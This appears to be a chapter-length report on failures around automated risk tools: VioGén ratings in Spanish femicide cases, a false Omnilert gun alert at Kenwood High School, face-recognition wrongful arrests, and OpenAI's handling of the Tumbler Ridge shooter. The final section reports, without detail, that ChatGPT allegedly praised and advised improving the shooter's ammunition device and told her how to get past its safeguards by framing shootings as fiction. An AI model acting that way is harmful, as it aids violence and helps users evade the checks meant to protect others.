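Stefany González Escarramán, 26, lived near Seville. In September 2016 she told the Guardia Civil that her husband had punched and choked her and thrown objects, one of which hit their three-year-old child. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a protective order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

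Her family sued the state and won in the Audiencia Nacional, a court in Madrid that hears claims against ministries. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021), a commentary by a Supreme Court judge, quotes much of the ruling of 30 September 2020. The names in the ruling are changed, but the dates, the place and the injuries match her case.

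The state's lawyer correctly argued that the police rating did not bind the judge, and the court accepted this. But the judge had used the rating as a reason to refuse the order. If the lawyer's argument had won the case, nobody would have been accountable for a rating that helped deny her protection.

The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the family's claim. Most of its members thought the rating could not have caused the death, and suggested that the family might claim for an error by the judge instead. The court preferred the dissenting opinion, which listed what the Guardia Civil knew or could have found out:

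- A medical report recorded injuries to her neck and face, while her husband had none.
- She had made an earlier complaint that he threatened her with a knife, and had withdrawn it.
- She said that he had forced her to have sex.
- His mother had witnessed the assault.
- She told staff at the town's equality office that he had once tried to kill his first wife.

Five days after she went to the police, her husband walked into the equality office while she was talking to staff there. They recorded that she trembled, wept and wet herself. The Guardia Civil was in touch with the office six days before she died but left the rating unchanged. The staff could not have changed it because, as García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez explain, many public bodies can look at VioGén, but only police can enter or remove information.

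The rules in force in 2016 made the error harder to correct. They set no deadline for reassessing a woman rated at negligible risk unless she had a protective order. The judge refused the order partly because of the rating, so no deadline applied to her reassessment.

The dissenting opinion's argument that the killing itself proved the rating wrong is weak, because even a correct estimate of low risk will sometimes precede a death. The injuries, the witness and the scene at the equality office are much better evidence, because police could have taken them into account at the time.

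### What the state paid for

Public bodies are easier to hold liable in Spain than in many countries, because they must compensate people for harm that their services cause even if nobody was negligent. The claimant still has to show that the service caused the harm. The court acknowledged that a higher rating might not have saved González Escarramán, but it held that the police had failed to recognise a foreseeable risk. It ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €180,000, with €20,000 going to each of her parents and €70,000 to each of her two children. The family had asked for about €376,000.

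The court did not examine the judge's refusal, because a claim for judicial error needs a separate procedure, which the family had not used. Yet when the court set the compensation, it listed this among the causes of the death that it had to consider, although nobody had been held responsible for the refusal.

The court also did not decide whether the officers or the formula had caused the mistake. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez point out that this made no legal difference, because the ministry is responsible for both. This helped the family, who did not have to prove what went wrong inside a secret formula. But the ministry could not learn from the ruling whether to retrain its officers or change the formula's weights.

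A later case shows that the state can take responsibility for failures at more than one institution in the chain. In 2018 Itziar Prats reported threats by her husband. VioGén rated the risk as low, and a judge refused to stop him seeing their two daughters. Seven months later her husband killed both girls. The Council of State found a series of errors by police, by people in the justice system and in the risk assessment, which officers had done with an outdated version of VioGén. The government acknowledged failures by both the Interior Ministry and the Justice Ministry, and agreed to pay compensation.

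Other families may find it harder to prove that a bad rating caused the harm. Molina Sánchez proposes compensating them for the lost chance of protection. If a court valued the harm at €200,000 and thought there was a 40% chance that proper protection would have prevented it, the state would pay €80,000. It would pay nothing if the chance was below 10%, and the full amount if it was above 75%. She would also make the ministry show that it had rated and protected the woman properly, because victims usually receive only their risk level and a general description of the system.

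This seems fairer than an all-or-nothing rule, particularly since the ministry holds nearly all the evidence. But the percentage would be hard to establish, because a score that predicts attacks does not show how many of them a patrol or an escort would prevent.

### Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their home outside Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, and police accepted the rating. They held her husband overnight, and he was free the next day.

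The police may have had too little information. They noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Her neighbours had heard her scream, and staff at her children's school had noticed signs of trouble, but they told The New York Times that police never interviewed them. Police have not released the assessment, so outsiders cannot check which answers produced the rating.

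A few days after the attack, the court gave Hemid a protective order, which was more protection than her risk rating suggested. According to her family and friends, her husband largely ignored it, moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law said he asked her court-appointed lawyer for help, and the lawyer replied that police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the first attack, her husband stabbed Hemid, who was 32, to death and then killed himself.

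If the brother-in-law's account is right, the rating had become a reason not to report new danger. A breach of a protective order counts as a new incident and should lead to a new assessment, but police can reassess the risk only if they hear about the breach. The lawyer was not supposed to screen reports to the police, but may have done so by guessing how they would respond.

Her husband died by suicide, so no criminal court would try him for the killing. The New York Times reported no finding against the police, the lawyer or the ministry.

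### Lina in Málaga

Lina, who lived in Benalmádena, near Málaga, went to the police in January 2025. Her former partner had been threatening her, and that day he had allegedly raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén rated her risk as medium. She asked a specialist court in Málaga for an order to keep him away from her and her home, but the judge refused. On 9 February she died in a fire at her flat. Her former partner had allegedly let himself in with his key, and police arrested him, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

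Police had 30 days after the assessment to contact Lina again. She died about three weeks after it, so they could have met the deadline without speaking to her before her death. A high rating would have required them to follow up within a week.

Chief Inspector Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga but did not handle the case, accepted that something had gone wrong with the assessment. She denied that it had led to the murder and said that only the killer was guilty. She is right about guilt, but that doesn't settle whether police or the court should explain their decisions. The court authorities did not allow the BBC to interview the judge who had refused the order.

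### How much police and judges rely on the rating

Reports often say that officers accept VioGén's rating 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC both trace this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times a similar figure ten years later, and Sanz Gallardo attributes it to an outside audit. The number may still be about right, but it does not come from several independent measurements, and the original study predates the forms police used for all three women.

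The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether officers are judging well or giving in to automation bias. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often men later attacked two groups of similar women: those whose ratings officers had raised and those whose ratings they had left alone. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the ratings affect decisions by police or courts.

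The three cases suggest that judges do not simply follow the rating. González Escarramán had a negligible rating and the judge refused her an order. But Hemid got an order with a low rating, while Lina did not get one with a medium rating. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, another judge in Málaga, said she uses VioGén as one element among many. She sometimes grants orders to women rated negligible or low, and sometimes finds that a woman rated medium or high is not in danger. The police are more closely tied to the rating, because each level comes with a set of measures.

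### The case for VioGén

The Interior Ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. If VioGén caused even a small part of this fall, it has protected many women. However, the figures don't show how much of it is due to VioGén rather than to other changes over the same period, such as the introduction of electronic bracelets or shifts in who reports violence. Medina considers VioGén's effectiveness unclear, although in 2020 he also called it "among the best things available" after comparing similar tools.

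Police need some way to decide whom to protect first. Espejo's officers in Málaga deal with about ten reports a day. VioGén rates nine or ten women a month, about 3% of the reports, as being at extreme risk, and each of them needs protection around the clock. A police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Without VioGén, police would still have to choose, and a young officer alone on a night shift might choose worse.

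A shared system also lets police follow a woman's case when she moves to another region. A high rating can save a life when it leads to action. Ángeles Carmona, who headed a judicial body that monitors domestic violence, described a man in Seville who was made to wear an electronic wristband because of his high rating. When police saw its signal moving quickly towards the woman's home, they broke in and stopped him from suffocating her.

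Some victims' groups argue that nobody who goes to the police should get a low rating, because reporting a man is itself dangerous. They may be right about the danger, but without more officers, raising everyone's risk level would leave less protection for the women at greatest risk.

### Learning from what happens afterwards

VioGén's designers seem to have learned what happened to the women it rated, at least in their research. They measured its accuracy in 2017, which required knowing which women had been attacked again, and they based the 2019 calculation on a study of killings. It is less clear whether the officer who filled in a form or the judge who read the rating routinely learns how the case ended.

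Even complete records can mislead, because police protection changes the outcomes they record. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez note that if police guard a woman with an extreme rating and nobody attacks her, the rating may look like a false alert when the protection worked. Suppose 40 of 100 such women would have suffered another attack, and police prevent 30 of these. The records would then show a 10% attack rate, below the 14% for women rated low. If designers adjusted the formula to fit these records without allowing for the protection, they could make it score the worst danger signs as harmless.

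Outside experts could check for errors like this, but the ministry has rarely let them see the data. In 2018 Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered a free and confidential audit, which the ministry did not accept. Eticas then examined VioGén from the outside, using interviews with survivors and public records, including data on women whose partners had killed them. López Ossorio dismissed the results because Eticas had not used VioGén's own data. His objection has merit, because a sample of deaths cannot show how well the score works for everyone else, but the ministry had not given Eticas that data. López Ossorio also fears that an external audit could endanger the women in the system. That risk justifies controlling who sees their files, but a confidential audit like the one Eticas offered could have avoided much of it.

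### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry introduced VioGén 2 in 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción no 1/2025 de la SES* (2025). The new system abolished the negligible risk level, so the lowest rating is now "low". According to Sanz Gallardo, officers must also collect more information about each woman's circumstances, and women receive personal protection plans. Molina Sánchez adds that the new protocol combined earlier rules on persistent attackers and on women who do not want to file a complaint. Officers now fill in the full initial form again after each new incident.

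Without a negligible level, a woman in González Escarramán's position would start with at least a low rating, and a judge could no longer read that police had found no appreciable risk. Removing that level would not have changed the ratings of Hemid, who was already at low, or Lina, who was at medium. The new interviews could matter more, because Hemid's neighbours and her children's school might have told police what she was too tired to explain. But interviews take time, and there were about a fifth more active cases in September 2026 than in 2024.

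The law that led to VioGén also provided for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, who could assess the man directly and give the judge a second opinion. Spain set up several teams after 2004, but cut back after the 2008 financial crisis. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that Spain's chief prosecutor for violence against women called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist.

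## Two false alerts that led police to the wrong person

In most of the cases so far, the danger was real and the response was too weak. A false alert can instead lead police to arrest or point guns at someone who has done nothing. In October 2025, an AI camera system in Maryland flagged a pupil's bag of chips as a gun, and armed officers handcuffed him although staff had already cancelled the alert. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after another police agency's face recognition search had identified him as a possible suspect. In both cases, someone had already recorded information that should have stopped the police, but it did not reach or did not influence the people who acted.

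### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, if the software rates a possible threat above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them to the school system. The system's Department of School Safety then validates or cancels the alert. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the department notifies the police if it validates an alert, and nobody takes further action if it cancels one.

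On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school system published this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and a county police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. As it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
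- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises what happened next according to a lawsuit by the four boys, who are all Black. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said. Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

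The principal's report came 13 minutes after the alert, which would have been very late if there had been a gunman. It also came 11 minutes after the cancellation, which left plenty of time to check whether the alert still stood.

### Who knew about the cancellation

Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigates public schools, examined the incident in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The people with the most important roles had different information and powers.

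| Who | The alert | The cancellation | Part in calling the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| School safety managers | Received it | Issued it | Call the police if they validate an alert |
| County police representative | Received it | Helped to issue it | Reviewed the alert with the managers |
| Principal | Received it by text | Received it by text but overlooked it | Was expected to go to the safety managers |
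| School resource officer | Heard of it from the principal | The principal did not mention it | Called the precinct |
| Officers sent to the school | Heard of a person with a weapon | Had not seen it | Responded to the call |

The principal opened the link in the first text, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook a second text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they had also tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

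The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the boys in the lawsuit, gives a more critical account of the same minutes. It says on its *Omnilert* page that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active. If so, the screenshot made the mistake harder to correct, because Omnilert could send a cancellation to everyone on its list but could not change a screenshot that a recipient had forwarded to someone else.

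It was also unclear who was allowed to call the police. According to The Baltimore Banner, a school system spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by going to the resource officer, then clarified that principals are expected to deal with the central security staff. The school system later said that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". That is hard to reconcile with what an alert contains, because a principal who sees what looks like a pupil with a gun will probably want to call someone, and few parents would want a rule against it.

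A county police representative had helped to cancel the alert at 7:06, but 17 minutes later other county officers arrived expecting an armed person. Similarly, in Queensland, one group of officers knew that Kelly Wilkinson was at high risk while another decided how urgently to respond to her complaint. The missing information would have made the response to her complaint stronger, but the response to the alert milder.

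### The claim that the system worked

Omnilert, the schools and the police each defended their own role. Blake Mitchell, an Omnilert spokesman, said the company's monitoring team had "verified" the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and had forwarded it to the schools within seconds for them to assess. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by raising an alert for people to check. The police said officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

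These statements are fairly accurate about the first two minutes. The software and the monitoring team made a mistake, and people with more authority corrected it quickly. But the statements leave out the text messages, which were also part of the system. If a cancellation is easy to overlook on a phone, and anyone who overlooks it can still send the police, the system can work as designed and produce an armed response to a cancelled alert. Similarly, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 met its standard when it handed control to the pilots.

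The police defence has the same weakness. Officers who hear that someone has a weapon have good reason to arrive prepared for one. Whether that information was reasonable is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what happened within their own force.

People also disagreed about the image. Mitchell said it still looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said, "It looked like a bag of chips." Several officers at the scene thought so too, as shown in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Omnilert declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand and the way the object reflected light, not just to the bag.

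According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The schools' experience suggests that staff should not take such a score literally. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required the schools to notify the police. Of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need the police. Other alerts may have had lower scores. But unless somebody has checked how many alerts with a score of 90% involve real guns, the score mainly measures how strongly the image resembled a gun. Because real guns are rare, that is very different from the probability that the object was one.

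The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives goes too far in the other direction. As Matthews points out, some of the alerts that didn't need police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A school may well want to know that a pupil is carrying a realistic toy gun, even if police aren't needed.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected racial bias in both the software and the principal's decision to raise the alarm. The inspector general found no bias in the alert because the software detects objects and does not consider race or gender. But software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Ruling this out would require comparing the rates of false alerts for different groups. Even if the software were fair, bias could still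 have affected the principal's decision.

### Who took the blame, and what changed

The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, called for the school system to hold the principal fully accountable, "including termination if warranted", and for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions. Some of the criticism is fair, because the principal's call brought the police. But the principal was also in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, as the last person at the school who could have stopped the mistake. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the school system described, because the school system provided no attendance logs. There had been no individual training.

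The school system and the police responded mainly with more training. They retrained administrators and police partners in November 2025, reminded school resource officers about after-hours procedures, and told principals to take any concerns to senior safety staff. The inspector general recommended that the schools' safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees the same display, and that the school system hold training twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations. Its three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert runs until 2027, according to The Baltimore Banner.

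The recommendation about the app is probably the most useful, because training relies on people remembering a rule in the few moments when they are most likely to forget it. An app can show "cancelled" across the image, although it cannot update a screenshot that someone has already sent.

Charles County, also in Maryland, had used the same software since 2023 but sent its alerts only to the security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, said that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. If a pupil has a toy weapon, for instance, his team usually sends the principal a picture and asks who the pupil is. This arrangement would have prevented the Kenwood call. But if there really is a gunman, the principal learns of it only when the security team passes on the warning, and no one else receives the alert if the team misses it. Baltimore County's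 spokeswoman noted that her district serves many more pupils, which may make a small central team harder to rely on.

In November 2026 the four boys sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They seek damages and a court order to stop the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) quotes Omnilert as saying it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced" and reports that the company was studying the complaint. According to the complaint, the system still operates at Kenwood.

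No court has tested the allegations. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) describes "a chain of human failures" that includes the company, the schools and the police. The case could bring all three before the same judge to answer questions about the same alert, which most of the forums in the earlier cases could not do, though the defendants may still blame one another.

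### How a lead became an identification in Detroit

At Kenwood the correction arrived after the alert. In Robert Williams's case the warning was on the document from the start.

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. An investigator at the shop's security company reviewed the footage and gave a copy to Detroit police. In March 2019 an image examiner at the Michigan State Police used face recognition to compare a still from the footage with the state's photo database. The software returned 243 photos, ranked by how closely they resembled the man in the still. An old driving licence photo of Williams was ninth. The examiner judged it the best match and sent a report to Detroit police.

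The report said in capital letters that it was "not a positive identification" but "an investigative lead only", and that it did not give police probable cause, the level of evidence American police need to arrest someone.

A Detroit detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up with photos of five other people and showed the line-up to the security investigator. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the footage. She picked Williams, and the detective used her choice to obtain an arrest warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

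Each handoff made the evidence look more certain. The examiner started with 243 possible faces and reported one to the detective as a lead. A witness then picked that person from a line-up, so by the time a magistrate considered the warrant, the case had a familiar and usually respectable form of evidence. The state police's warning applied to the report, and because the case no longer seemed to rest on the report, the warning lost its effect without anyone deleting it.

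The security investigator's choice in the line-up added very little to the search, though. She was in effect comparing Williams's photo with the footage, as the examiner had already done. An eyewitness who remembered the thief's height or voice could have contributed something new, but the investigator could only confirm that Williams looked like the man in the video, which was why the software had selected him.

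### The 2024 settlement

When the American Civil Liberties Union sued Detroit police for Williams in 2021, supporters of face recognition called his arrest an unfortunate but isolated mistake, according to the ACLU of Georgia. Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid Williams $300,000 and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
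- They may not hold a photo line-up based on a face recognition lead unless independent and reliable evidence also links the person to the crime.
- They must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- They must audit all cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups matters most because it addresses the step that turned the lead into an identification. A ban on arrests based only on the software would not have protected Williams, since the detective could have cited the witness as additional evidence.

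Williams could sue because he knew that face recognition had led police to him. Someone whose case file mentions only a line-up might never find out. The audit can find such cases without waiting for a complaint, but the settlement binds only Detroit's police, not other forces that receive the same kind of search results.

### Angela Lipps and two police departments

A year after the settlement, police in North Dakota made a similar mistake. Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived more than 1,900 kilometres away in Tennessee, spent over five months in custody, accused of bank fraud in a state she said she had never visited.

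The search began in West Fargo, a separate city from Fargo with its own police department. According to Ratanpal (2026) in *Fargo-Moorhead News*, West Fargo police were investigating a case similar to one in Fargo and ran the suspects' fake identity cards through their own face recognition software. The software came from Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of photos collected from the internet. KQ2 reported that West Fargo police told CNN the software had identified "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", wording that describes a resemblance rather than an identification.

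A Fargo police detective followed up the lead by comparing surveillance footage with Lipps's social media accounts and her Tennessee driving licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). In court documents, the detective reportedly wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle. PPC Land reports that nobody from Fargo police contacted her before the arrest.

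On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Lipps at home in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, A&E reported. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before she was moved to North Dakota, according to Particle.news' *Wrongful Arrest After AI Match Prompts Fargo Police Policy Shift*. Prosecutors dismissed the charges in December, after records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She left custody on Christmas Eve. The Jerusalem Post noted that the dismissal was without prejudice, so prosecutors may bring the charges again.

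Fargo police first said that they had used the right safeguards and that the arrest was based on more than the face match (MPR News, *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed*, 2026). About a week later the police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that the department had made mistakes. Ratanpal described this as an apology, while Reason reported in its headline that the police had refused to apologise.

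Before the arrest, a detective had also looked at other photos, but this was another check of whether Lipps looked like the suspect, as the security investigator in Detroit had done with Williams. Checking her whereabouts would have been a much better test, and the records that eventually freed her already existed when police sought the warrant.

Zibolski partly blamed the mistake on the link between the departments. He said that Fargo's leaders had not known that West Fargo had bought its own system, would not have allowed its use, and had since prohibited it. Fargo normally relied on state and federal databases. Yet Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department* lists a $1,000 payment from West Fargo police to Clearview in 2020, based on the city's own spending records. At least one Fargo detective was using the system's result, so information was also failing to pass from Fargo's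 investigators to their leaders.

Fargo police could also have tested the lead by sending the surveillance images to North Dakota's State and Local Intelligence Center, but detectives did not do so at first, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match*. When they later did, the center's analysts returned other possible suspects. A list with several names would have made it much clearer that Lipps was only one candidate.

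By September 2026 Lipps was suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software. A ban on West Fargo's system removes one source of doubtful leads, but a match from a state database would cause the same trouble if detectives again checked it only against more photos.

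### Why similar-looking photos are weak evidence

A resemblance is weaker evidence when it comes from a large database, because a larger database contains more people who happen to look like the thief. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the thief to satisfy a careful reviewer. In a town of 50,000, a suspect who looks that much like the thief is quite likely to be the thief. In a database of 50 million people, about 50 innocent people would pass the same test. The software finds them efficiently, and every reviewer who compares the photos will agree that they look like the thief.

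Several checks of this kind fail together, like the two reviewers in the first section who miss the same dangers. The European Union requires two people to verify certain biometric matches separately, but this rule would have the same weakness if both people only looked at the same two photos.

Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance would break this pattern. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. He showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and he sued the detective, who he says relied only on a face recognition match.

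In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also held that, at this stage, the detective could not rely on qualified immunity, a doctrine that often shields American officials from lawsuits.

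The ruling makes it riskier for an officer to ignore a caveat. According to the complaint, Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. The Michigan State Police had printed a similar warning on their report, but neither measure was enough by itself. However, the ruling concerns an arrest allegedly made with no corroboration, so it leaves open how much weight a line-up like the one in Detroit would carry. A detective worried about liability could hold one mainly to strengthen the file.

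Other pending cases involve different combinations of institutions. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, covers a wrongful arrest lawsuit in Nevada about police reliance on a private security system. In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing several law enforcement agencies over his arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). When one organisation runs the search and another makes the arrest, the first can say that it supplied only a lead, and the second can say that it relied on a trained partner. If a plaintiff sues only one of them, that organisation may blame the other.

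### Corrections and caveats need different remedies

The Kenwood cancellation could reach only the people Omnilert knew about, and the principal had brought in someone else. The remedy is to make people check an alert's current status before they act on it, however they first heard of it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and that they tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.

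This should take only seconds if the systems are connected. But it would not have helped at Kenwood if the dispatcher had heard only about a suspicious person with a weapon, and so had no reason to look for an AI alert. The resource officer or the principal would first have had to say where the information came from.

The group also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This is harder to defend, because reviewers will sometimes cancel a true alert, and a principal who can see the gun should not have to persuade them before calling the police. A better rule might let anyone report a new observation at once but require a check before anyone reports the original image again.

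Even a perfect system for sending updates would not have fixed the problem in Detroit, because the state police's caveat never changed. Later documents have to repeat that caveat. If every line-up record and warrant application had to state that software first suggested the suspect, how many other candidates it returned, and what independent evidence police had found, a magistrate could see how little the line-up added. The statement would also help defence lawyers, who otherwise may not know to ask about the search.

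More disclosure also has limits, because a magistrate who sees the same warning on every application may stop noticing it, as doctors do with repeated reminders. Detroit's rule against holding the line-up without other evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone reading carefully at the end of the process.

### The evidence in favour of these tools

The strongest possible benefit of gun detection is a warning before anyone fires. Baltimore County's schools and police showed a county councilman examples in which, he said, Omnilert had captured information that "helped prevent bad outcomes". They may be right, but without published details nobody can tell whether staff would have noticed those dangers anyway. The figure of fewer than 1% is also compatible with some real successes. If Omnilert had forwarded 3,000 alerts, up to about 30 could have needed the police. The most useful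 evidence for the system would be a count of how many alerts involved real guns, and who else had seen those guns.

The same company, Omnilert, also faces a lawsuit over a real shooting. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville, where its system was running but issued no alert before the gunfire. Omnilert has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. In May 2026 a survivor sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, alleging that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed such limits.

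If distance was the cause, a lower threshold might not have helped. In general, though, a vendor has a reason to forward more doubtful images if it fears lawsuits over missed guns, and fewer if it fears lawsuits over false alerts. This choice is easier when cancellations are handled well, because a school can tolerate more false alerts without sending armed officers to its pupils.

Face recognition has done better in tests. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches of a database with 26.6 million photos. But those tests mostly used good portraits, and they measured how often the software found people who were in the database. A still from a shop's camera can be far worse than a portrait, and if the thief isn't in the database, any match will be to an innocent person.

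It is also hard to say how often the technology leads police to arrest the wrong person. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. That number is small if police ran hundreds of thousands of useful searches, but it includes only people who discovered the match and proved their innocence. Someone who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail would not be counted. Police could calculate the rate by recording the outcome of every search, including those that led nowhere, and Detroit's audit of its old warrants was a start.

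## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned a user whose conversations about gun violence had alarmed some of its staff. It did not tell the police, because it decided that the conversations fell short of its own threshold for doing so. The following February the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The police had never received an alert, unlike in Detroit and at Kenwood High School, where they gave one more weight than it deserved.

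### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI's automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the rules but that the case did not warrant a referral. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the review process in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February.

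OpenAI's staff disagreed about the second decision. The system flagged the conversations several times that month, and employees debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government from two McGill University researchers. Survivors and victims' families are now suing OpenAI. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

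In Noeline Dalzell's case, officials could not agree on who should have taken the lead. If the plaintiffs are right about OpenAI, two people recommended a call and somebody above them refused, so it should be easier to identify who has to explain the decision. But a reviewer's written recommendation can become evidence against the employer, so a cautious company might tell its reviewers to write less down.

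Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after police had published her name. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two Mother Jones articles about what she and the chatbot reportedly discussed. ChatGPT reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her that she could bypass its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

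A ban protects a company's service from a user, but not other people. In this case, the ban may even have made the danger harder to see, because a reviewer who found the second account without knowing about the first would have had only part of the user's history.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices the town, received the first call from the school at about 1:20 p.m. Local officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire, according to the RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026). The officers could hardly have arrived faster, so only an earlier warning could have given them a chance to prevent the killings.

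OpenAI contacted the RCMP about the banned account after the shooting, and shared the second account with them when it found it. The public learned about the ban from the press ten days after the shooting.

### The threshold and how it changed

In June 2025 OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified such planning in the account, based on what it could see at the time.

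O'Leary's letter said that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The company now allowed for someone being about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Outside experts also helped with difficult cases. O'Leary said that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

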